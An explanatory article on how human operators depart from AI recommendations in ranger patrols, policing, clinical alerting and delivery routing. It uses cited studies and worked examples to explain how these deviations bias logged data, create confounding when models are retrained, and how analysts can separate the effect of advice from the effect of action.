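# When human operators deviate from AI recommendations and the system learns from the results

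## Recommendations, actions and the records they leave

A recommender is software that advises a person on what to do next and that developers later retrain on records of what happened. The operator is the person who receives the advice and makes the decision. Park rangers, police officers, clinicians, warehouse workers and delivery drivers all work with recommenders, and they follow only some of the advice. A deviation is any case in which the operator's action differs from the recommendation, whatever the reason. Deviations can change how a case turns out, and they also change the data developers use to build the next version of the software.

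Suppose a recommender sends a team of rangers to sector A of a park in the wet season. The track is flooded, so the team drives to sector B, finds four snares and records them in the park's database. Such detours are ordinary. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami et al., 2019) describes many rivers in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary that rangers cannot cross until the dry season. Srepok's database is SMART, patrol-record software that more than 800 protected areas were using by 2019. It stores the position, date and time of each observation, the patrol leader, the means of transport and what the rangers saw. The record would therefore include the snares in sector B, but not the recommendation to visit sector A or the flood that prevented the visit.

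Some months later a developer assembles the next training set. Xu and colleagues, working on the poaching-prediction system PAWS, divide a park into cells of one square kilometre and the calendar into three-month periods, with one row of data per cell per period. The row's label is 1 if rangers found signs of poaching and 0 if they did not. Its inputs include features such as rivers, roads and animal density, plus the distance rangers patrolled in that cell during the previous period, since past patrols may deter poachers. Because the rangers found signs of poaching on the morning's detour, a cell in sector B is labelled 1, and the distance they patrolled there counts towards that cell's inputs for the next period. Sector A, where they found nothing, gets a 0, or the developer leaves it out if they discard negatives from cells that were barely patrolled. The advice to go to sector A may have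 been good, but nobody checked, and the new model will probably rate the sector lower than if the rangers had got through and found snares.

### The cycle

The same steps recur wherever people work with software of this kind:

1. The recommender receives a description of the situation, *x*: a map of the park, a patient's chart, a list of parcels.
2. It issues a recommendation, *r*.
3. The operator takes an action, *a*, which may or may not match *r*.
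4. An outcome, *y*, follows.
5. Somebody, or some program, stores part of this in a log.
6. Developers retrain the recommender on the log, and the new version advises on the next situation.

A deviation enters at step 3 and affects everything after it, including the next round of advice. Engineers call this kind of cycle a feedback loop, since the model's output shapes the data used to train its successor.

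Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, write step 3 as *a* ~ P(· | *r*, *x*), which means that the action *a* is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the recommendation *r* and the situation *x*. Estimating those probabilities requires a log that groups past actions by the recommendation the operator had received. Ma and colleagues also have to assume that people's responses stayed the same while the log was being collected. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, use a simpler model. The operator follows the recommendation with probability θ, the compliance rate, and otherwise does what they would have done without the software, which is their baseline behaviour.

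The compliance rate does not show which cases people deviate on. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, give an invented example with two equally large groups of patients. The software recommends treatment for everyone, but treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and has no effect in the other. If clinicians follow the advice for 90% of the patients who benefit and 50% of those who do not, compliance is 70%. If they instead follow it for 50% of those who benefit and 90% of those who do not, compliance is still 70%, but bad outcomes are 4 percentage points more common overall.

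In policing, intensive care and delivery, people's responses to AI recommendations produce data for later ones. A police hot-spot map marks the blocks where a model predicts the most crime. Officers patrol some of those blocks and other places too, and the incidents that they and the public report are used to make the next map. At the University Hospital of Bern, a model called BEACON warns intensive care clinicians of circulatory and respiratory failure. They may respond with a blood test, whose result is used in later predictions. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) report in *A global log for medical AI* that 16.5% of logged alarms came in the first hour after admission, when physicians are already watching closely, and the team stopped sending physicians those alarms. A delivery driver may rearrange the recommended order of stops to suit the parking or the customers, and the route driven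 becomes a training example for the next routing model.

The fields differ in ways that matter for retraining:

| | When the outcome is known | Whether it shows without anyone acting | Whether an adversary reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger patrol | Same day, if rangers find anything | No; a snare that nobody looks for stays off the record | Yes, poachers can move |
| Police hot-spot map | Hours to weeks, as reports come in | Partly; victims report burglaries, but drug offences surface mostly where officers look | Yes, offenders can move |
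| Clinical alert | Often hours to days | Mostly, though treatment can prevent the event that the alert predicted | No |
| Delivery route | End of the shift | Only for the route driven; the planned route's time stays unknown | No |

### What goes missing

Logs often lack the recommendation. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, published 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018. The files give the order in which each driver visited the stops and a grade for the quality of that order, but not the order Amazon had planned. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery*, used these data to model how drivers depart from plans, so they had to assume that the plan was the sequence of delivery zones with the shortest total travel time. The assumed plan matched the driver's first zone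 on only about 21% of the test routes, although Mo and colleagues also write that most drivers follow large parts of their planned routes. Without the planned order, *r*, we can't tell whether drivers reorder their zones that often or Amazon's plans were not the shortest routes.

An action missing from the record can do more damage, because it can reverse what the data seem to show. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes tuberculosis patients in Mumbai who confirm each dose electronically, while health workers watch a dashboard and step in when someone stops. The data recorded the doses but not the interventions. A run of missed doses often came just before a stretch of good adherence, most likely because a health worker had intervened. A model trained on the doses alone could predict that patients who miss doses need little help. The researchers compensated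 by using what they knew of the rules health workers follow in deciding when to intervene. Their approach identified 21% more high-risk patients than the heuristics then in use.

Even a patrol database that stores "recommended A, went to B" leaves out the reason for the deviation. The same entry could result from a flood, an informant's tip about sector B, or a team's dislike of the long drive to A. A tip is private information, which is something the operator knows about the case that is missing from the software's inputs. It would justify a higher estimate for B that day. A flood would not, because it affects the track but provides no information about poachers.

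Noori and colleagues propose a standard log for medical AI, MedLog, with nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. It keeps the recommendation, an improvement on the Amazon files. But it puts clinical actions in the same field as patient outcomes, and it records clinicians' reasons only if they volunteer them as feedback. In a pilot with tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians annotated 1,105 of 3,406 records.

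### Forms of deviation

An override is a deliberate deviation. The operator has considered the advice and chosen something else, for good reasons or bad ones.

A deviation is forced when circumstances leave the operator no choice, as the flood did. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department had this problem when it tested software that scheduled ticket inspections on Metro trains. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports four interruptions in five trials. Officers had to write citations, make arrests or handle emergencies, so they missed their next scheduled train and often abandoned the rest of the schedule because it no longer applied. A developer who counted the skipped inspections as overrides would wrongly treat them as decisions to reject the schedule.

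These schedules also illustrate partial execution, since the officers had carried out the early part. Rangers in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park had too few people to patrol every block that Xu and colleagues had selected for a field test, and the researchers counted finds only in the cells that rangers reached. In medicine, a recommendation can fail to be carried out even after a doctor agrees with the software and prescribes the drug, because the patient never receives it.

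Finally, the operator may never have seen the advice. The tetanus pilot classed an alert as "handled" if the clinician interacted with it and "ignored" otherwise. An "ignored" alert could therefore be one that the clinician read and decided against acting on, or one that appeared while the clinician was busy at another bed. Yang and colleagues similarly note that when a log records only that a recommendation appeared on a screen, it is uncertain whether the recommendation played any part in the decision.

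To distinguish disagreement with the advice from failure to carry out a decision, Yang and colleagues put an intended decision between the recommendation and the treatment. Let α be the share of cases in which the clinician, after considering the advice, intends to follow it, and β the share in which the patient gets what the clinician intended. In a deliberately crude model, where every failure of execution flips treatment to no treatment or the reverse, treatment matches the recommendation in a share αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β) of cases. This share is 0.74 both for a hospital with α = 0.8 and β = 0.9 and for one with α = 0.9 and β = 0.8. Clinicians at the first hospital disagree with the software more often, while the second has more trouble delivering the intended treatment, but a log of only recommendations and treatments would look the same at both.

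Agreement is ambiguous too, because the operator may have done the same thing anyway. At Murchison Falls, the researchers did not tell rangers which blocks the model rated high-risk. In the first trial, the rangers still walked about 4 km per high-risk cell, compared with 1.3 km per low-risk cell.

### Cause and effect in a log

Retraining is useful insofar as it improves the answer to the causal question of what will happen if the operator takes one action rather than another. Statisticians express this question using potential outcomes. On the flooded morning there were two, *y*(A), the number of snares the team would have found in sector A, and *y*(B), the number in sector B. The effect of choosing B over A is *y*(B) − *y*(A). The team learned that *y*(B) was four, but nobody will ever learn *y*(A). Every row of every log lacks the outcome of the action not taken, so analysts estimate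 average effects by comparing many cases.

The usual methods assume that one case's outcome does not depend on how other cases were handled. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) points out that retraining a model breaks this assumption, because earlier patients' outcomes change the model, which then affects how later patients are treated.

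Comparing cases goes wrong when whatever led the operator to an action also affects the outcome, a problem called confounding. In an invented example, the software recommends sector A every day, and a patrol there finds snares on 20% of days. On 30 days out of 100, an informant phones with a tip about sector B, and the rangers go there instead and find snares 60% of the time. Without a tip, a patrol in B would succeed only 10% of the time. After 100 days the log shows 70 visits to A with 14 successes and 30 visits to B with 18, but it doesn't record the tips. A model trained on this log estimates a success rate of 60% for B and 20% for A, so it recommends B every day. If the rangers now follow the recommendation, they succeed on 18 of the days with a tip and 7 of the days without one, for a total of 25 successful days, compared with 32 when they were overriding the old software.

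Confounding is harder to spot in real records. Noori and colleagues found that clinicians in Bern ordered a lactate test within four hours of a BEACON circulatory alarm 74% of the time, against 60% in comparison periods. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or patients may have been visibly getting worse, which set off the alarms and independently worried the doctors. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

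Randomisation removes confounding by letting chance make the choice. If a coin toss decided each morning between A and B, tips would be equally common on both kinds of day, and B's success rate would be near its true average of 25%. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) argues that systems that choose their output partly at random run small experiments all the time, provided the log keeps enough information about the odds. With a human operator, however, randomisation can determine only what the software recommends, because the rangers still decide where to drive.

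Most retraining involves no coin flip. In supervised retraining, developers fit a model to the logged cases so that it predicts a recorded label from the recorded inputs. The label may be an outcome, such as snares found, or the operator's own action, as when Mo and colleagues train a model to reproduce the order in which drivers visited their zones. Either way, the model learns what tended to happen given how people behaved at the time. Testing it on held-out records does not expose the problem, because the people in those records behaved the same way. In the example with the tips, visits to B would also succeed 60% of the time in a held-out sample.

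Something similar happened with BEACON. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so a recent test is a sign of danger, and the model had come to rely partly on that sign. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, its average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The developers had anticipated the effect and checked for it before deployment, but their check left out the time points with missing measurements, where the effect is harmful, and they reported it as minor. Updating a model with new data can introduce the same problem. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates that added laboratory results to existing models, one of which predicted hospital admission. Clinicians may order tests because they already expect to admit the patient, so the updated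 model may partly be predicting their intentions.

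## How often operators depart from advice, and whether they are right to

Operators often reject advice. Hospital prescribing software warns clinicians when, for example, a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018) compares the planned and actual order of stops on 55,525 routes that a large soft-drink company ran in the United States and Mexico. Delivery crews departed from the planned order on 75.1% of them.

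The two figures count different things. Li and Phillips count a route as deviating if the crew changed any part of the order, so one small change is enough. A crew that left the plan at one stop in ten, at random, would deviate on about 75% of 13-stop routes, because 1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.75. The soft-drink crews changed much more than that, with 55.3% of segments differing from the plan on the routes where they deviated, or roughly 42% of segments across all routes. They therefore followed the plan on most segments but on only a quarter of routes. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, quote the 75% as a share of deliveries, though it is a share of routes. Li and Phillips also excluded depots and months with no recorded deviations, because they suspected data-entry errors. If some of those crews had kept to the plan, the true rate is lower.

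An override rate also depends on how much useless advice the software issues. Suppose a hospital's software produces 100 alerts a day, of which 10 point to a real danger. If clinicians act on those 10 and dismiss the other 90, the override rate is 90%. If the hospital then switches off 80 of the useless alerts, the rate falls to 50%, although clinicians treat the remaining alerts as before. Timing also matters, because a medication alert arrives after the clinician has chosen a drug, so following it means reversing a decision, whereas a route plan arrives before the driver has set off.

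It is also not always clear whether the operator received any advice. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul studied 1.4 million parcel deliveries that couriers for Cainiao, a large Chinese logistics company, made in Shanghai over six months. They did not know what navigation tools the couriers used. They predicted travel times between stops, computed the fastest order for the remaining parcels, and checked whether the courier's next stop was first in that order. It was in 47% of cases. That figure describes either the couriers' baseline behaviour or a mixture of that and their responses to whatever app they had.

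The number of options also affects agreement. With two parcels left, the Shanghai couriers chose the computed next stop 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With 14 or more left, they chose it less than 30% of the time, compared with at most 7% by chance. Raw compliance rates would therefore make the couriers seem closest to the optimal route with two parcels left, even though they did only slightly better than chance there.

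### Why operators deviate

Operators sometimes have information that the system lacks. In 2015 and 2016, police in Philadelphia tested HunchLab, software that predicted where crime would happen during the next shift and picked three 500-foot squares in each district. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) describes what researchers heard on about 100 ride-alongs. Two officers complained that a homicide had happened a block or so outside one of their squares and that the squares had not moved in the following days. Shootings sometimes provoke retaliation nearby, and the officers seem to have expected it. The researchers recorded the officers' opinions but did not test whether patrols based on them would have prevented more crime. In other cases the operator's information is enough to show that the recommendation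 is wrong, as when Alibaba's packing workers find that an order cannot go into the recommended box.

Operators may also want something different from what the software optimises. The Philadelphia officers assigned to the squares did not have to answer radio calls from elsewhere, and some grew angry listening to calls they thought they were not allowed to attend. They felt they owed it to their colleagues to do their share of the work and to help anyone in danger. The rules let them back up officers who asked for assistance, but early in the experiment not everyone understood this. Payment can also give operators a reason to depart from advice, as in Singh and colleagues' example of a primary care doctor whose software recommends starting a heart-failure drug. If insurers pay for each visit, referring the patient to a cardiologist brings in more fees and lowers the doctor's perceived legal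 risk, so the doctor may refer the patient despite agreeing with the software about the drug.

Saving effort is harder to establish as a motive, because an easy choice can also be a sensible one. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul modeled how couriers choose among their remaining stops. A stop's odds of being chosen were 65% higher if it was next on the computed route, but couriers tended to pick another stop once the computed one was about 37% further away in both distance and time. Distance influenced them more than predicted travel time did. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul interpret this as a preference for quick wins at the expense of the whole route. They also found that couriers favored nearby stops more strongly during the evening rush hour, when a courier might reasonably want to complete a delivery before traffic got worse.

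Their review of earlier research includes a clearer example. Ibanez and colleagues (2018) found that radiologists departed from their assigned sequence to do quick tasks first and to group similar ones together, and that this lowered their productivity. But the more experienced radiologists were more productive even though they deviated more. The review also describes research by Arora and colleagues (2024) on delivery drivers who recorded deliveries as failed without attempting them. Someone retraining a routing model on those records would mistake a driver's decision for a forced deviation.

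Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Some of the Philadelphia officers were distrustful without needing to see any. One said that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life", and supervisors asked researchers whether they really thought a computer could predict anything. Yet the department's officers generally accepted ordinary crime maps, which used the same data to show where crime had already happened.

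Other officers did judge the software by its results, but a few shifts are a poor test. Two objected that the software had sent them to roughly the same squares three nights in a row and that no violent crime had occurred there. Violent crime is rare in any single 500-foot square, so three quiet nights are likely even if the square is much more dangerous than its neighbours. The patrols may also have deterred crime there.

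A clinician can agree with advice and still lack the skill to carry it out. Singh and colleagues describe a nurse practitioner, two years out of training, who knows that guidelines recommend the heart-failure drug but has never started a patient on it alone, and so refers the patient to a cardiologist. The example is hypothetical, and they do not measure how often this happens, but it shows why an override can be a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Acceptance is also a poor guide when a clinician approves nearly everything without thinking.

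The evidence on fatigue includes a trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several large language models, in a hospital emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The four-week trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 14% chance eight hours later.

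Yesil attributes the decline in use to tiredness. But a department may also get busier as a shift goes on, and tiredness within shifts does not obviously explain a decline from one week to the next. Doctors may have lost interest once the system was no longer new. The trial also measured only whether doctors used the system, not whether they agreed with it. Because use was uneven, a log kept for retraining would contain too many cases from early in the shift and too many radiology consultations, for which doctors had about three times the odds of using the system.

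Finally, people may dislike being told where to go. In a year-long experiment that began in November 2012, West Midlands Police instructed officers in the south of Birmingham to make 15-minute foot patrols of crime hot spots at least three times per shift, and tracked them by GPS in their radios. *The Collateral Consequences of GPS-Led Supervision in Hot Spots Policing*, by Wain, Ariel and Tankebe, reports a survey of these officers and of others in Coventry who patrolled on foot without the tracking or the timetable. Replies came from 38 officers in Birmingham and 42 in Coventry. The Birmingham officers found 15-minute patrols less useful than the Coventry officers did, and were more likely to say that their supervisors assigned duties unfairly and hardly ever explained decisions.

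Wain and colleagues conclude that the Birmingham officers resented losing their discretion. But the Coventry officers were more likely to believe that hot-spot policing curtailed an officer's freedom to decide where to patrol, which fits poorly with that conclusion. Bad management could explain some of the discontent. A month after the force introduced sheets listing tasks and intelligence for the patrols, only one sergeant was still updating them. Nobody assigned officers to the two areas at random or surveyed them beforehand. The Birmingham officers were also both tracked and directed, so the survey cannot separate the effects of tracking from those of direction. It measured only attitudes, so we don't know whether the officers who disliked the patrols skipped more of them.

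### Whether deviations improve outcomes

Logs don't record what would have happened if an operator had followed the advice, but an experiment can estimate the average effect of letting operators deviate. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report one at a retailer of replacement car parts in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*. The retailer's merchants, who decide what to stock, could override a data-driven tool, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

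That average combines gains and losses. The merchants' overrides raised profits on products in the growth stage of their life cycle and lowered them on mature and declining products. A plausible reason is that the tool has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know which car models are about to need it. For a part that has sold steadily for years, the records probably contain most of what the merchant knows. If the pattern persisted, the retailer would earn more by allowing overrides only on growth-stage products than by allowing all or none.

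What merchants can change may also matter. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could adjust the forecasts that go into an inventory algorithm. Profitability rose by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The web appendix lists 24 merchants and 17,476 products, only 521 of them in the growth stage, so new products alone probably do not explain the gain. One possible explanation is that adjusting a forecast lets merchants contribute what they know about demand and leaves the remaining calculation to the algorithm, whereas overriding the algorithm's output replaces both the forecast and the calculation. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

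In the later experiment, Kesavan and colleagues measured both forecast accuracy and profit, and found that better forecasts need not mean better profits. A developer who scored operators' adjustments by forecast error, and kept only those that reduced it, could therefore discard some that made money.

No comparable experiment exists for delivery crews, only comparisons of the routes they drove with the routes planned for them. Li and Phillips added up the straight-line distances between stops and found that, on routes where crews deviated, their order was 2.6% longer than the planned one. The extra distance had little to do with how often crews deviated. American crews deviated on 79.8% of routes, but those routes were only 1.7% longer, while Mexican crews deviated on 45.8%, and theirs were 12.1% longer. Averaged over all routes, including those driven as planned, deviation added about 1.4%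 to the distance in the United States and 5.5% in Mexico.

Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations add no economic value. Their measure, straight-line distance, cannot really support this because it leaves out traffic, parking and the hours when shops accept deliveries. It would count a crew as having made a mistake if they drove an extra kilometre to reach a supermarket before a queue formed at its loading bay.

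The Shanghai couriers seem to have lost far more. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul estimate that the routes the couriers chose would take a median of 54% longer than the computed optimum. The median was almost the same for couriers with more than 11 days in the job as for newer ones, but the newer group had a higher mean because some of their routes were very inefficient.

However, the 54% compares two predictions, since nobody drove the optimal routes. The model that predicted travel times was trained on journeys couriers had chosen. If they avoided a connection because of a locked gate or a long wait for a lift, the model had little data on how slow it was. Optimisation makes this worse, because an algorithm that searches thousands of routes for the lowest predicted time will tend to find one whose time the model has underestimated. The errors were large enough to matter, as the routes the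 couriers did drive took a median of 51% longer than predicted.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul tested whether couriers were deviating to avoid traffic. If they were, the routes that looked least efficient should have beaten their predicted times, but the data showed no such relationship. This is evidence against the idea that couriers were using private knowledge of traffic. They may have had other reasons, such as reaching an office before it closed, which the study could not check because it had no data on customers or parcels. The couriers probably did choose some inefficient routes, but how much time they lost is uncertain.

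### A test for private information

Operators may have useful knowledge even when their decisions lose money on average. Merchants, for example, may know things that the tool does not, but lose more through bad habits than they gain from that knowledge. Alur and colleagues devised a statistical test for the narrower question of whether human decisions reflect private information, and applied it to medical triage. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) explain the test in *Discretion in the Loop* and adapt it to college advising.

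The test compares cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart. Imagine ten pairs of patients. The two patients in each pair have identical charts, but only one has internal bleeding, and a doctor has predicted bleeding for one of the two. Software that uses only the chart must give both patients the same risk. If the doctor also knows nothing beyond the chart, each prediction has a 50% chance of being right, and the probability of getting at least nine pairs right is 11/1,024, or about 1%. A doctor who gets nine right is probably using something else, such as the patient's pallor.

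Real data are less tidy, so the general procedure relies on shuffling:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs, *x*, are the same or nearly the same.
2. Make a copy of the data. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human decisions.
3. Calculate how far the decisions in the copy are from the outcomes, using the mean squared error.
4. Repeat this to produce *K* shuffled copies, and count the number, *J*, with a smaller error than the real data.

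If the decisions contain no information about outcomes beyond what is in *x*, the real data are statistically like another shuffled copy, and their error is equally likely to have any rank among the copies' errors. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good by luck, and it equals (*J* + 1)/(*K* + 1). If 4 of 999 copies beat the real data (*J* = 4, *K* = 999), it is 5/1,000. A swap changes the error only if the two cases differ in both decision and outcome, so the test has little power when a decision or an outcome is very rare.

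When the human decision is purely a prediction, passing shows that the operator's predictions reflect something outside *x*, but not that they are better than the software's. A doctor might be good at telling which of two patients with identical charts is sicker, yet read charts so badly that the software makes fewer errors overall. In that case, the best predictor would probably combine the doctor's predictions with the software's.

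Most operators take actions, and an action can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets a harmful drug. Among patients with identical charts, those who get the drug do worse, so the doctor's decisions predict outcomes. Schechtman and colleagues look for actions that predict either better or worse outcomes, so this doctor would pass their test without knowing anything about the patients.

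Schechtman and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call expertly targeted action. The action must improve the outcome, the operator must have chosen it because of information the algorithm lacks, and it must help more in cases where that information applies. They prove that no analysis of inputs, actions and outcomes alone can establish all three conditions, by constructing two causal models that generate the same data although only one contains expertise. Passing their version of the test guarantees only that the action changes the outcome for some people, that information outside *x* influences some of the operator's choices, or both.

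Schechtman and colleagues used data from a randomised trial at Georgia State University. One group of students had specially trained advisers, supported by software that flagged academic risk, and the other had the university's standard advising. After six years the first group's graduation rate was 7% higher. Because the trial compared two whole programmes, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the advisers' judgement. The researchers therefore used the advisers' records of 3,507 meetings with 424 students, which list 20 kinds of intervention, and tested each kind separately.

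Five types of intervention passed, and they made up 67% of the interventions on record. Students whose advisers helped them develop a degree plan were more likely to have a high grade average that term, and students who received a recommended schedule were more likely to return the next term. The other three types predicted lower grades: telling a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule, and discussing problems with progress towards a degree.

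Those three results could mean that the advisers did harm. They could equally mean that the advisers recognised students in trouble and helped them, but not enough for them to catch up with classmates whose records had looked the same. The positive results are also ambiguous, because a student who intends to come back next term has more reason to ask about a schedule. The recommendation may therefore predict the student's return without contributing to it.

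The advisers' written comments offer some support for the kinder interpretation, since they mention personal circumstances, money problems and how engaged a student seemed. In one case that Schechtman and colleagues adapt, an adviser built a schedule around classrooms close together for a student whose medical condition made long walks impossible. Software working from administrative records would probably have no data on the condition.

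But some of the information the test attributes to advisers may be information that software could easily have. Schechtman and colleagues matched students on the semester and their characteristics at enrolment, but not on the grades they had earned since. An adviser who called in a student after a bad term would therefore appear to be using private information, even though the grades are in the university's database. The researchers also had no records of the software's risk alerts, so they could test whether the advisers' actions predicted outcomes, but not whether the advisers were following or overriding the software.

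Failing the test is weak evidence that an operator lacks expertise. An adviser might identify every student heading for a bad term and help each one just enough to match the grades of the classmate they are paired with. Both students in each pair would then get the same grades, so the adviser's actions don't predict grades and the test doesn't detect the adviser's skill.

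## Separating the effect of advice from the effect of action

A developer who has logged recommendations, actions and outcomes still has to decide what to attribute the outcomes to. The effect of advice is how much issuing a recommendation changes the outcome, whether or not the operator follows it, while the effect of action is how much carrying out the recommended action changes the outcome.

Developers can confuse the effect of advice with the effect of action by logging each recommendation as if somebody had carried it out. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, mention online advertising, where an algorithm picks an ad but a sales team's hand-written rules sometimes replace it. If the log lists the algorithm's choice, clicks on the replacement are credited to the ad it replaced. Developers can also make the opposite mistake of comparing cases by what operators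 did while ignoring why they did it. The informant's tips in the earlier example caused this problem.

### One set of shifts, four answers

Suppose a park runs 200 patrol shifts, each with a different team, and the software recommends searching the river on 100 of them, chosen at random. Among the 100 teams that get the recommendation, and likewise among the 100 that don't, 10 have a tip about the river and go there regardless, 50 go only if the software recommends it, and 40 never go because mud blocks their route.

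| Teams | Shifts in each hundred | Success rate | Successful shifts if told | Successful shifts if not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go regardless | 10 | 80% at the river | 8 | 8 |
| Go only if told | 50 | 50% at the river, 30% elsewhere | 25 | 15 |
| Never go | 40 | 20% elsewhere | 8 | 8 |
| All | 100 | | 41 | 31 |

A successful shift is one on which the team finds snares. An analyst with the full log could calculate the benefit of the river in four ways:

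| Comparison | Calculation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| By advice (intention-to-treat) | 41 of 100 told, against 31 of 100 not told | 10 points |
| By action (as-treated) | 41 of 70 at the river, against 31 of 130 elsewhere | about 35 points |
| Only shifts that matched their instructions (per-protocol) | 33 of 60 told and went, against 23 of 90 not told and stayed away | about 29 points |
| Difference by advice, divided by difference in compliance (complier effect) | 10 points ÷ (60% − 10%) | 20 points |

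The park gains 10 points by telling teams to search the river, given how these teams respond, and a manager deciding whether to issue the recommendation needs this figure. A developer who records all 100 shifts that received the recommendation as river visits, and the other 100 as visits elsewhere, gets the same 10 points but mistakes them for the benefit of searching the river. This underestimates the benefit for teams that respond to advice, because 40 of the teams told to go never went and 10 of the others went anyway. Della Penna and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of patients with chronic illnesses do not take their prescribed medication. A model that counts every prescription as medication taken will therefore tend to underestimate the benefit of drugs that work.

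Teams at the river found snares 35 percentage points more often than teams elsewhere. That difference could help a park predict where teams will find snares and decide where to station the truck that collects them. It is a poor guide to where teams should go, because 20 of the 70 river visits followed a tip, and teams that succeed only 20% of the time worked 80 of the 130 shifts elsewhere.

Keeping only the shifts that matched their instructions undoes the randomisation. Random assignment had made the two groups of 200 alike, but the analyst removes 40 weak teams from the told group and, from the other group, 10 teams that had tips. The groups now differ before anyone leaves the station. The 29 points reflect how shifts turned out when teams did as the software intended, and they combine the benefit of the river with the differences between teams.

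The 20 points are the true effect of going to the river for the 50 teams in each hundred whose choice depends on the advice, since they succeed 50% of the time there and 30% elsewhere. Statisticians call such teams compliers. We can work out from the log how many compliers there are, but not which teams they are, because a team that was told to go to the river and went may be a complier or may have had a tip.

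None of the four figures measures the effect of sending every team to the river. Measuring it would require knowing how the teams with tips would have done elsewhere and how the 40 blocked teams would have done at the river, and neither happened. A manager who makes the river compulsory, or builds a bridge over the mud, cannot assume a gain of 20 points.

The example also uses exact averages, which real shifts would not produce. With 100 shifts in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 10 points would run from about −3 to 23. Dividing by the compliance difference doubles both the estimate and the width of the interval, which becomes roughly −6 to 46.

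### Errors in either direction

Comparing by action exaggerated the river's benefit, but in the Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment of 1981 it made arrest look less useful. *Partially Identified Treatment Effects under Imperfect Compliance* (Siddique, 2009) reanalyses the experiment's records of 312 suspects. Officers carried pads of forms in random order, and the colour of the top form indicated whether to arrest the suspect, order the suspect to leave for eight hours, or mediate. They could deviate if they recorded a sufficient reason, such as an assault on the officer or a victim's demand for an arrest. In nearly all the deviations, officers arrested a suspect when the form prescribed something milder.

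Siddique's figures imply that officers arrested about 99% of the suspects assigned to arrest and 20% of the others. In official records for the next six months, the rate of repeat violence against the same victim was 9.6 percentage points lower among suspects assigned to arrest. Comparing suspects by whether officers arrested them gives a difference of only about 7.6 points, and comparing only the cases where officers followed the assignment gives 10. Dividing 9.6 by the 79-point difference in arrest rates gives an estimated reduction of about 12 points for suspects whose arrest depended on the assignment. Angrist (2006), in *Instrumental Variables Methods in Experimental Criminological Research*, recommends this kind of correction for criminological experiments and applies it to Minneapolis.

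The comparison by action gives the lowest estimate because the arrests officers made against the form's instruction were in riskier cases. Of those suspects, 18% were violent again, compared with 11% of those arrested as instructed. But the sample is small, and the 90% confidence interval for the 9.6-point estimate runs from 0.7 to 16.5, so chance could account for the gaps between the four estimates.

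Confounding can make a harmful action look beneficial. In an example from Della Penna and colleagues, healthy, rich patients always take a treatment, while poorer and less healthy patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. The treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Untreated poor patients score 0, treated poor patients −0.25 and treated rich patients 0.75. Suppose the two groups are equally large and software recommends the treatment at random to half of each. Treated patients then average about 0.42 and untreated ones 0, so a model trained on actions would recommend the treatment to everyone. The treatment also looks beneficial if the comparison includes only patients whose treatment matched the advice, because treated patients then average 0.25 and untreated ones 0. When all patients are compared by the advice they received, those who were recommended the treatment average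 0.25 and those who were not average 0.375. Dividing this difference of −0.125 by the 50-percentage-point difference in treatment rates (100% versus 50%) gives the true effect of −0.25.

Recording actions is still worthwhile. If the reasons people deviate have nothing to do with how they would fare, comparing by action gives the right answer and uses every case, whereas comparing by advice understates the effect. Della Penna and colleagues prove that each of the three direct comparisons beats the others in some population, and the developer does not know beforehand which population they have. Algorithms that learn while they advise can try all three, as a later section explains.

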